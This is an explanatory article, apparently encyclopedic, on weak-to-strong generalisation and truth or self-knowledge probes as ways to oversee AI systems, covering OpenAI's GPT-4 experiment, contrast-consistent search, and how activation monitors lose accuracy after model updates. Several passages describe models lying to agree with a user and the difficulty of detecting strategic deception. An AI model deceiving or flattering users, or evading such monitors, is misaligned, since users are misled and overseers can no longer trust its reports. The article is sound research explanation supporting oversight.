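# Robustness of weak-to-strong generalisation and self-knowledge probes

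## Supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalisation and self-knowledge probes are two methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a capable model trains on labels from a less capable one and becomes more accurate than those labels. A self-knowledge probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) to predict whether an answer is right, or whether the model represents its own statement as false. Each method has worked in some experiments and failed in others, sometimes after ordinary changes to the data or the model.

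Developers steer today's language models largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This needs raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of intricate code, where no reviewer could reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. They call the problem of making such models behave as intended superalignment.

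Bad ratings slow training, and if raters cannot see a certain kind of mistake, training will also reward answers that contain it. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) attribute this problem to the training objective and expect that larger models alone will not fix it.

One response is to train on the imperfect labels anyway. A model that can write complicated code presumably has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels only have to indicate which of its existing representations the trainer wants it to use. The other response is to leave the model's behaviour unchanged and look for that representation in its activations. Both rely on the model already having the knowledge, and both can fail in the same way. On easy training examples, the truth coincides with other things, such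 as what a person would say or what the model is about to say. A student or probe that has learnt one of those instead will appear to work until it is tested on examples where that differs from the truth.

### Weak supervisor, strong student, strong ceiling

Researchers study the training response at one remove, with a small model in the place of people. The set-up, which goes back to OpenAI's 2023 experiment with GPT-2-level supervisors for GPT-4, involves three trained models:

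1. The weak supervisor is a small model that researchers fine-tune (train further) on correct labels. It then labels a fresh set of examples, with whatever mistakes it makes.
2. The strong student is a larger pretrained model that trains on the weak supervisor's labels.
3. The strong ceiling is the same larger model trained on correct labels. It serves only for comparison.

The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

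PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right and the ceiling 80%. A student at 70% has closed 10 of the 20 points between them, so its PGR is 0.5. At 80% the PGR would be 1, and at 60% it would be 0. A student at 55% does worse than its supervisor and has a PGR of −5/20, or −0.25. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports negative values on image classification when the supervisor had to label unfamiliar pictures.

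PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. A student at 91%, with a supervisor at 90% and a ceiling at 92%, scores 0.5 despite improving on its supervisor by only one point. PGR also doesn't measure how good the ceiling is. If the ceiling is 65%, a student with a PGR of 1 is still wrong 35% of the time.

### How a linear probe reads activations

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and passes the list through layers, each of which revises it. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that many probe experiments use, the list has 8,192 entries. A linear probe takes the list from one layer, multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results to get a score.

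Fitting the probe means choosing the weights, and the simplest recipe needs only averages. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, put thousands of trivia questions to a model and saved the activations at the last token of each question. They let the model answer, marked the answers, and averaged the saved activations separately for the questions it got right and the questions it got wrong. The difference between the two averages, w, is the probe's direction. For a new activation h, with μ the point halfway between the averages,

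score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

If each activation has only two numbers, and the average is (4, 1) for right answers and (0, 1) for wrong answers, then w is (4, 0) and μ is (2, 1). A new activation of (3, 5) differs from μ by (1, 4), and its score is 4/4 = 1, which puts it on the right-answer side of the midpoint. The second entry has no effect on the score because both averages have the same second entry.

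Logistic regression is the common alternative. It adjusts the probe's weights until the probabilities it computes from the scores fit the labels as well as possible. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, use it to look for deceptive reports by AI agents. Because an agent's transcript has thousands of tokens, they take the highest token score as the transcript's score. Both methods leave the model frozen, so training a probe takes little compute. Once Moreno Cencerrado's team had the activations, fitting took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor.

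There is a reason beyond cost for keeping the classifier this simple. A large network trained on activations could work out the answer for itself, whereas a weighted sum can do very little work of its own. If it succeeds, the information was lying fairly open in the activations. (That the information is there does not prove that the model uses it.)

Most of these studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If a probe gives three right answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.5 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value well below 0.5 means that the probe ranks cases backwards. AUROC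 depends only on the order of the scores, so calculating it doesn't require a cut-off.

A monitor in use needs a cut-off, though, and AUROC can overstate how well it works at that cut-off. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes for high-stakes requests before and after changes to the underlying model. The median drop in AUROC was only 0.014, but with the false-alarm rate held at 1%, the share of high-stakes requests the probes caught fell by a median of almost 12 percentage points.

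*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) uses AUROC instead of accuracy in the PGR formula. On one of its twelve datasets, the floor and ceiling both rounded to 0.64, leaving almost no gap to recover, and the PGR of the seven probing methods ranged from −23.80 to 5.38. These values are meaningless because PGR divides by that gap, and the same caution applies to any average PGR that includes such tasks.

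### Three different questions for a probe

Papers on probes use similar words for quite different targets, so it helps to keep three questions apart.

Moreno Cencerrado's probe predicts whether a given model will answer a given question correctly. It uses the activations after the question and before the first answer token, when there is not yet a statement that could be true or false.

*Is this answer correct?* Here the probe has to pick out the truth, whatever the model goes on to say. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two probes on the same activations, one for the correct option and one for the option that the model will choose. The second was the more accurate, often above 90%. But the first got more questions right than the model did, so on some questions the correct option was recoverable from the activations of a model that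 then chose another. (Some of that gain may come from the correct labels used to fit the probe, as opposed to anything the model had worked out.)

*Does the model represent its own statement as false?* This question concerns lying, unlike the other two, which concern error. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) study it in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, partly using cases in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with a user.

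A model that wrongly represents Sydney as the capital of Australia, and says Sydney, gives an incorrect answer without lying. A model that represents Canberra as the capital but says Sydney to please an insistent user gives the same incorrect answer and is lying. If the first model is told to lie and says Canberra, its answer is correct but still a lie. In this last case, a probe for correctness should classify the answer as correct, and a probe for lying should classify it as a lie. If the two probes never diverge in this way, at least one of them is measuring something other than what it is named for.

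The questions also differ in how hard it is to get labels. An answer key is enough to label the first two, but labelling the third requires knowing what the model believes. Ying and colleagues asked the model each question without any context and took its reply as its belief. They then asked again, adding the biography of a user with, say, a doctorate in mathematics who favours a different answer, and counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. This is reasonable, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind show in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt can sometimes appear to change the belief itself. If the model has adopted the user's view, it is being honest when it repeats it. Smith and colleagues also distinguish lying from strategic deception, the systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, and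 argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception.

### Training a truth probe without labels

The methods above all need labels, but they are meant for situations where labels are poor. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in the 2022 paper, replaces labels with the logical constraint that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

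The method takes a yes-no question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (call this x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). It collects the model's activations for both. From every "Yes" activation it subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations, and it does the same for "No", since otherwise the easiest thing to detect would be which of the two words ends the text. A weighted sum, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, then gives a probability that each version is true. Training looks for the weights that make this loss as small as possible, on average over all the questions:

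loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first part, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence term, is small when at least one of them is near zero.

Suppose that for "Are cats mammals?" the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.3. The consistency term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.3² = 0.09, for a loss of 0.10. A probe that always returned 0.5 for both would be perfectly consistent, but the confidence term penalises it with a loss of 0.25. A probe that returned 0 for both would have a confidence term of 0 but a consistency term of 1. Training therefore moves the pair towards something like 0.95 and 0.05, where the loss is 0.0025. Averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), here 0.8 and 0.7, gives the original pair's answer, a probability of 0.75 for "Yes".

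If the two numbers are swapped, so that "Yes" gets 0.3 and "No" gets 0.8, the loss is still 0.10. The loss therefore doesn't determine which end of the probe means "true", and researchers have mostly still used labels to decide. The 2022 paper reports the better of the two readings on the test set, though it also sketches a way to choose without labels. Mallen and colleagues use a labelled validation set. The loss is also not specific to truth, since any other property that flips between the two versions of a question can satisfy it. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, have built datasets in which the method picks up such properties instead of truth.

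The first results were still encouraging. Across five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In an early robustness test in the same paper, a run of wrongly answered questions was placed before the real one. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The wrong answers did not mislead most of the other models, so this evidence comes from one model and one kind of misleading prompt.

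### What can change between training and use

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a method was built on and the data it is used on. Test data from the same source as the training data is in-distribution, and all other test data is out-of-distribution. These methods can face several kinds of shift, and passing a test of one kind is weak evidence that a method will handle the others.

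The simplest kind of distribution shift is a change of inputs, as when a probe trained on trivia is applied to school mathematics. Moving from easy questions to hard ones is another example. Mallen and colleagues treat it as one of two shifts under which any method for supervising a more knowledgeable model must work, because trustworthy labels exist only for questions that people can answer, and the method is needed for the others.

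A supervisor may also be unfamiliar with the data it labels. Jeon and colleagues compare this to a radiologist reading scans from a different machine than usual. They distinguish the data used to train the supervisor, the data it labels for the student, and the data used to test the student. All three came from the same distribution in OpenAI's original experiment, but Jeon and colleagues train the supervisor on a different distribution from the other two. This makes the supervisor's labels worse, although the student is still trained and tested on the same kind of data.

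The kind of falsehood can also change. A probe may be trained on plain false statements about the world and later have to detect when a model is flattering a user. The wording and subject can be ordinary, but the model's reason for saying something false is different. This is close to Mallen's other shift, from contexts where a model's output tracks the truth to contexts where it does not.

Finally, the model can change. Developers may apply a training recipe worked out on small models to a much larger one. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), for example, Anthropic moved a method from a model of 4 billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4. Probes are also vulnerable to retraining, which developers do often, because a probe's weights fit one particular set of activations. Duan fitted probes to two open models, froze the probes and updated the models. AUROC dropped by 0.05 or more in roughly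 1 to 3% of cases after quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, and in 43 to 54% of cases after fine-tuning. New probes fitted to the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was still there but had moved. A realignment that needed no labels repaired all 111 of the damaged cases on which Duan tried it.

That helps with maintenance, provided someone knows that a repair is due. The evidence is also somewhat indirect, because Duan's probes flagged such things as harmful requests and personal data, and none of them detected truth or correctness. Their fragility varied widely, from large drops in 8% of cases for refusals to 57% for personal data, and there is no obvious way to tell where in that range a self-knowledge probe would fall.

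### Why failure can go unnoticed

Every number so far depends on correct labels. PGR requires them twice, to train the ceiling model and to grade the student, and AUROC requires them to sort the cases into positive and negative. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge in a footnote that such labels will not exist for tasks that people cannot evaluate. Canavan and colleagues say the same of their own test sets.

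Researchers test supervision methods on tasks whose answers they know, and withhold those answers from the method. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob, such as accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high. They fitted probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, where the best method recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers. This is a fairly demanding test, but the hard questions were the hardest quarter of a dataset with known answers, which in the addition task meant larger numbers. Applying the result to questions that defeat human experts is an extrapolation, and Mallen and colleagues say they could not run the experiment on such questions because they had no ground truth to measure against.

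In real use, a failure would not be obvious. A probe returns a score for any activation, including those from questions on which it does not work, and the student's answers do not show whether the student has failed either. Imagine a yes-no task of 100 questions on which the supervisor is right 60 times, and a student that disagrees with it on 20. The student scores 80% if the supervisor was wrong on all 20, and 40% if the supervisor was right on all 20. With a ceiling of 80%, the PGR is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, but the rate of disagreement is the same, so someone without the answer key could not use it to tell the two students apart. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI list as an open problem whether such errors can be reliably estimated without labels.

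## OpenAI's 2023 experiment with GPT-2-level supervisors for GPT-4

Weak-to-strong generalisation takes its name from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the first paper by OpenAI's superalignment team, published in December 2023. Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on labels from models about as capable as GPT-2, which dates from 2019. They wanted to know how much of its ability GPT-4 would still show after this training.

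The supervisors were small models from GPT-4's family rather than GPT-2 itself. Models in the family shared the same general architecture and pretraining data, and the largest used roughly ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. All were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants.

For the language and reward-model tasks, the team split each set of labelled examples in half, trained the supervisor on one half, and had it label the other. For chess, they drew separate samples instead. In a talk posted in February 2024, Burns and colleagues gave example accuracies of about 62% for a GPT-2-level model and 90% for GPT-4, both trained on correct labels.

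### Results from plain fine-tuning

The team ran this procedure on three kinds of task. The first used 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to yes-no questions. For example, a multiple-choice question became several question-answer pairs, and the model had to judge whether each answer was right. The team balanced the datasets so that guessing would score 50%.

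The second task was chess puzzles. The model read the moves of a game up to the puzzle position and had to write the best next move. The supervisor and student each trained on 50,000 puzzles, and the test set had 5,000.

The third task came from ChatGPT's training, in which a reward model scores responses and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce responses that score well. OpenAI had a large private collection of conversations in which people had marked the better of two responses, and the models had to predict which response the person had preferred.

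| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 0.2 even at very wide gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 at narrow gaps | Falls |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Roughly flat |

Students did better than their supervisors in nearly every pairing, even though training rewarded them for agreeing with the supervisor. Better supervisors also led to higher performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language and chess tasks.

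The last column matters most for superalignment, because the gap between people and models will presumably widen. The language results are encouraging on this point, but the chess results are not. Some chess students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without any fine-tuning. PGR can't show this, because it doesn't include the model's performance before fine-tuning.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

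Plain fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy between the student's prediction and the weak label. For a yes-no question, if f is the student's probability of "yes" and y is the target,

CE(f, y) = −[y log f + (1 − y) log(1 − f)]

For any given label y, this loss is smallest when the student's prediction f equals y. The student therefore minimises its training loss by reproducing the label, including any mistake in it. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, its PGR would be zero.

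In the experiments, when the gap between supervisor and student was wide, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell, sometimes before the first pass through the data was complete. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have given a PGR about 0.15 higher than training to the end, but identifying that point requires correct labels.

The team's remedy was to add a second term:

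loss = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

Here w is the supervisor's probability of "yes", and f̂ is the student's current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The first term pulls the student towards the weak label, and the second pulls it towards a more confident version of what it already predicts. The weight α, which sets the balance between them, started at zero and rose over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so that the student could learn the task from the weak labels before its own predictions counted for much.

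The two terms add up to a single cross-entropy with a blended target, (1 − α)w + αf̂. Suppose the right answer to a question is "yes", and the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 while the student gives it 0.9. Under plain fine-tuning the target is 0.4, which pushes the student towards the wrong answer. With α at 0.75 and the student's prediction rounded to 1, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so the student barely moves and still answers "yes". Even if the supervisor gave "yes" a probability of 0 (w = 0), the target would be 0.75.

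The loss would have kept the student at "yes" just as firmly if the right answer had been "no". The method therefore assumes that a strong model is usually right when it confidently disagrees with a weak one.

The rounding also used some outside information. The team moved the cut-off in every batch, rather than fixing it at 0.5, so that exactly half of the examples rounded to 1. This was appropriate because they had balanced the datasets themselves. Adjusting the cut-off made little difference for most pairs of models and datasets but a large one for a few, and the team reports negative results for confidence losses without it. The adjustment is also practical only when there are few possible answers, so the loss does not carry over easily to tasks like writing code.

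On the language tasks, the loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for small students, and it hurt performance on two or three of the 22 datasets, mostly ones where larger models did not reliably do better even with correct labels. In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues placed GPT-4 trained this way under a GPT-2-level supervisor somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so a PGR near 0.8 still left it below its predecessor.

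Replications with smaller open models have found much less benefit from the confidence loss. EleutherAI used the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than plain fine-tuning on 16 of them, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight gain for GPT-2-series models on a harmlessness dataset, using a smaller α of 0.2. Neither result contradicts OpenAI's, since OpenAI's curves show little benefit at about the sizes EleutherAI used. But they mean that the jump to 0.8 is evidence only about very wide gaps between supervisor and student. Later baselines on small open models have also stayed low, with two Anthropic researchers reaching 0.23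 after tuning four earlier methods.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Bootstrapping replaces one large step with several small ones. The smallest model labels data to train a slightly larger one, which then labels new data for the next, and so on up to the largest. The idea predates the experiment, as alignment researchers had long suggested aligning a slightly superhuman model first and then using it to help align a more capable one.

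Chess was the natural place to try training through intermediate models, because PGR there was decent at narrow gaps and poor at wide ones. In an invented example, a supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, and three successively larger models have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. If a direct jump to the largest model has a PGR of 0.1, the final student solves 26%. If each small step has a PGR of 0.4, the first student solves 28%, the second about 41% and the third about 56%, for an overall PGR of 0.6. Each student falls short of its ceiling before supervising the next, so the gaps widen from 20 points to 32 and then 39, but the calculation assumes that PGR stays at 0.4.

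In the real experiment, which used two intermediate models, bootstrapping kept accuracy rising with the size of the final student, whereas with plain fine-tuning it had levelled off. Bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. The team's explanation is that PGR on those tasks didn't fall as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so smaller steps had little to fix. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) describes a similar limit in a chain from a weak model through GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o-mini, where bootstrapping gave some protection against the weak model's errors but still passed on too many of them.

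### The poor result on reward models

Reward modelling is the closest of the three tasks to how developers use human judgements, and neither the confidence loss nor bootstrapping improved results on it. Burns and colleagues took the low PGR as a sign that reinforcement learning from human feedback could scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

They suspected that base models already represent whether a review is positive, but not which response a rater would prefer. To create that representation, they first trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including both good and bad responses but not the ratings. They then fine-tuned it on the weak labels. The extra training raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, even though they measured it against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4 when they also stopped fine-tuning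 at the best point, but they needed the correct labels to find that point. People or stronger models had written some of the responses, so the extra text may also have given the student hints of good behaviour that a real superhuman model would not get. In the 2024 talk, the speakers said they still did not really understand why reward models did worse.

The experiment also did not include training an assistant with the resulting reward models. Doing so would have tested them much harder, because reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards high-scoring responses, including those scored highly by mistake. The paper lists this as an open problem.

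Each task thus had a different best method, which the team identified by checking results against correct labels. They kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of this process, so the headline results are not just a product of tuning. Someone supervising a superhuman model would have to choose a method without those labels. EleutherAI, whose results also varied widely between datasets, concludes that weak-to-strong training needs a validation signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

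### Future models may copy human errors more easily

Burns and colleagues named two differences between their experiment and the real problem, both of which could make the results look too good. One is that a future model trained on human labels may easily imitate the labeller. People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, so the model will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the person's mistakes.

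OpenAI's students had no comparable practice at predicting small models and were surprisingly bad at it. Larger students repeated their supervisors' mistakes less often. If future models copy people more readily than these students copied small models, the measured PGRs overestimate what human supervisors would achieve.

In an extreme version of this, the team added a line to every prompt that gave the supervisor's verdict and asked for the student's opinion, so the student could easily copy the verdict. The average PGR fell to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. A human supervisor would not normally leave the answer in the prompt, so these results are closer to a worst case than to what we should expect in practice.

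A subtler experiment used linear probes on science questions. The supervisor was a probe that could read only some of the entries in a model's activations, and the student was a probe that could read all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student hardly improved on the supervisor. The team then randomly flipped some correct labels until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, and a student trained on these was much more accurate than its labels. Finally, they added random flips to labels from a supervisor that read 300 entries. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

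Human raters surely make both kinds of error. They slip at random, but many also fall for the same confident tone or plausible bug, and on this evidence the shared mistakes are more worrying. The obvious test is to use people as the supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest third-grade schoolchildren in the 2023 paper and people labelling outside their expertise in the 2024 conference version. Comparing models trained on these people's labels with models trained on equally accurate labels from a small model would show how much the kind of error matters.

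The GreaterWrong essay *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues that GPT-4 would easily have learnt to mimic the fine-tuned GPT-2 if its pretraining data had included a lot of that model's output. Researchers could also test this without human labellers, by adding increasing amounts of a supervisor's output to a student's pretraining data and seeing whether PGR falls.

### The tasks may have appeared in the pretraining data

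The other difference is where the student's knowledge came from. Simple science questions like those in the test very probably appear in GPT-4's pretraining data, along with human-written answers, so the weak labels may only have had to point the student towards a kind of text it had already seen. Pretraining data can't contain human demonstrations of an ability that no human has. If a model acquired such an ability another way, such as through reinforcement learning, weak labels might not bring it out as easily.

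One of the paper's own results fits this worry. With five correctly answered examples in the prompt, the largest models came close to the accuracy of fine-tuning on many of the seven language tasks tested this way, so the knowledge was evidently not hard to elicit. Chess may have been a less favourable case because the games in GPT-4's pretraining data, though played by reasonably strong players, did not always show the best moves. PGR was lower on chess, but this is only suggestive because chess also differed from the language tasks in other ways.

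For a cleaner test, the team used images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were linear probes on two DINO models, which learn from images without labels. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. With AlexNet's labels, the probe on the smaller DINO model reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the probe on the larger one reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%. The PGRs were 0.58 and 0.42, so weak labels can bring out knowledge that a model never saw put into words. Still, people recognise objects in photographs easily, so it is hard to say how far this result applies to abilities beyond theirs.

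Later work has confirmed that pretraining matters. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the procedure on hundreds of versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models, saved at different points in pretraining. Only students from later versions beat their supervisors. This doesn't settle the question of leakage, because longer pretraining both exposes a model to more answers and improves its general representations. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to pretrain two models for equally long, after removing everything resembling the test tasks from one model's data. If PGR dropped sharply for that model, the original results would be weak evidence about knowledge that people have never written down.

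### Supervisor, student and test data came from one distribution

Copying and leakage could both be problems even when the supervisor labels the kind of data it was trained on, and the main experiment used only such data. The team split each language dataset in half and kept related questions in the same half, so the supervisor did not label near-copies of its training questions, but both halves contained the same kind of data. A supervisor that was 62% accurate on test questions would therefore be about 62% accurate on the questions it labelled. People overseeing a superhuman model could not assume that their accuracy would carry over in this way, because they would be labelling work unlike anything they had learnt to judge.

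In an appendix, the team fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles and tested them on hard ones, which is the nearest thing to a distribution shift in the study. Fine-tuning improved the models' performance on the test set as a whole, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as they had without it, or slightly worse. The training labels were all correct, so the experiment measured only the effect of difficulty, not what happens when a supervisor's judgement degrades. In the 2024 talk, the speakers named generalisation to unfamiliar data as an open question.

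## Why a student can beat its teacher, and what a wider gap does

Any improvement on the supervisor has to come from weak labels that the student fails to reproduce. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

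A model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

### Where the misfit bound comes from

The proof assumes that pretraining fixes the features the student computes from each input, and that fine-tuning only chooses a function of those features, such as a weighted sum.

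Suppose a supervisor marks a batch of essays that all deserve a 1. Half are long and get 1.6, and half are short and get 1.2. The student's features capture quality but not length, so it has to give every essay the same mark, and the mark that best fits the supervisor's is 1.4. The supervisor's mean squared error is (0.6² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.20, and the misfit between the student's marks and the supervisor's is 0.2² = 0.04. The student's error is 0.4² = 0.16, which equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The student's features can't express the supervisor's bias towards long essays, but they can express its general leniency, so the student still marks every essay 0.4 too high.

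In geometric terms, the student's predictions are the closest it can get to the supervisor's. If the truth is also within the student's reach, the line from supervisor to student meets the line from student to truth at a right angle or a wider one, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the inequality. This requires four things:

- The task is to predict a number, and squared error measures success.
- The functions that the student can choose from form a convex set, which means that it can also choose any weighted average of two of them. Weighted sums of fixed features satisfy this. Fine-tuning a whole neural network generally doesn't.
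- One of those functions gives the true answer for every input.
- Training finds the function that fits the supervisor best over the whole data distribution, and not only on a sample from it.

A second theorem relaxes the last two conditions but adds extra terms to the bound. One is proportional to √ε, where ε is the error of the student's best available function. If ε is only 0.01, √ε is 0.1, which could easily cancel a misfit of 0.05. The other extra terms shrink with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so halving them takes sixteen times as many labels.

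When Charikar and colleagues tested the result in simulations and on predicting the properties of molecules, the gain was close to the misfit, but the inequality didn't always hold. On one molecular dataset, all eight students had a larger error than the supervisor's error minus the misfit (for the best student, 1.07 against 0.90). Ranking the students by that difference still identified the best one, but calculating it requires the supervisor's true error, and therefore correct labels.

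*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the bound to classification and defines misfit as KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The bound then guarantees a lower cross-entropy, which usually goes with more right answers but doesn't ensure them.

A large misfit can mean that the student gained accuracy or lost it, depending on which model has the better features. When Charikar's team swapped the two models, so that the student had the worse features, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student had lost. In another simulation, with little pretraining data, the larger network learnt the worse features, so the larger model isn't always the stronger one. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) similarly proves that agreement between a supervisor and a student cannot by itself identify how much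 the supervisor is worth to that student.

### The bound covers only one distribution

All the terms in the inequality are averages over the distribution on which the student was fitted, so the bound can fail on other data. In the essay example, suppose the next batch contains only short essays. The supervisor's error on them is 0.2² = 0.04 and the misfit is also 0.04, so if the bound applied, the student's error would be zero. But the student still gives every essay 1.4, so its error is 0.16, four times the supervisor's.

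Only the mix of essays has changed. The proof fails because 1.4 was the closest the student could get to the supervisor on the old mix but is no longer the closest on the new one. Retraining the student on the supervisor's marks for the new batch would restore the inequality, but the student would then copy the supervisor's 1.2. Someone would also have to notice that the data had changed. If the new essays were unlike any the supervisor had learnt to mark, the supervisor's error, from which the bound starts, would be larger.

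### Enough weak labels, but not too many

The misfit bound takes a trained student as given and doesn't explain why the student would fail to copy its supervisor. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, derive the student's success or failure from the number of weak labels. They study linear classifiers on a yes-no task, with a supervisor whose labels are barely better than coin flips. The student could represent the supervisor exactly, but its features emphasise the true distinction more. Its accuracy is

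accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) · arctan(signal / noise)

where the signal is how much of the true distinction survives in the student's trained weights, and the noise is everything else in them. A ratio of 0.1 gives an accuracy of 53%, a ratio of 1 gives 75%, and a ratio of 10 gives 97%. As the problem grows, the ratio goes to zero if the student has too few weak labels and to infinity if it has enough, so the student ends up either guessing or making almost no mistakes. The threshold between these two phases depends on how strongly each model's features emphasise the true distinction.

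Nearly useless labels can be enough, but the theorem's assumptions favour the student. It assumes that the features are Gaussian, that the supervisor's features are a subset of the student's, and that the number of weak labels stays below an upper limit. Wu and Sahai expect, but have not proved, that a third phase would appear if the student's features also gave some emphasis to the supervisor's mistaken direction. With enough labels, the student would then learn to imitate the supervisor.

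Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove something similar for linear regression where the student is no more capable than its supervisor. With too few labels the student learns too little, and with too many it inherits the supervisor's noise. Depending on the data, the number of labels that helps can fall in a single interval, in two separate intervals, or anywhere up to the number of parameters. When they gave the student more features than the supervisor, too many labels still removed the gain in some settings, while in others extra labels helped if the student had enough features. They also cite a large study by Busbridge and colleagues of language models trained on other models' outputs, in which too many labels eventually removed the gain even when the capability gap was wide.

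In these accounts, limited data protects the student from noise, meaning errors that would change if the supervisor had trained on a different sample. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that when most of the supervisor's error is of this kind, a suitable student can always improve faster with scale than its supervisor. Systematic errors are harder to remove, as OpenAI's experiment with partial probes also showed.

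*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* shows that if the supervisor has a systematic bias and the student simply fits its labels, the student's expected error is at least the square of that bias. Pulling the student back towards its starting point only replaces part of the supervisor's bias with the student's own. This is consistent with the misfit bound, because the student here can represent the supervisor's function exactly. Given enough data, the misfit would be zero and the bound would guarantee no gain.

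That paper's remedy is to have the strong model rewrite the labels before they are used for training. In one example, the weak model Falcon 7B had to answer questions in the style of a pirate and named the wrong actor for a film role. GPT-3.5, shown other pirate answers as examples, picked up the style and named the right actor. This works only if the desired behaviour combines things the strong model can already do.

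### What pretraining has to supply

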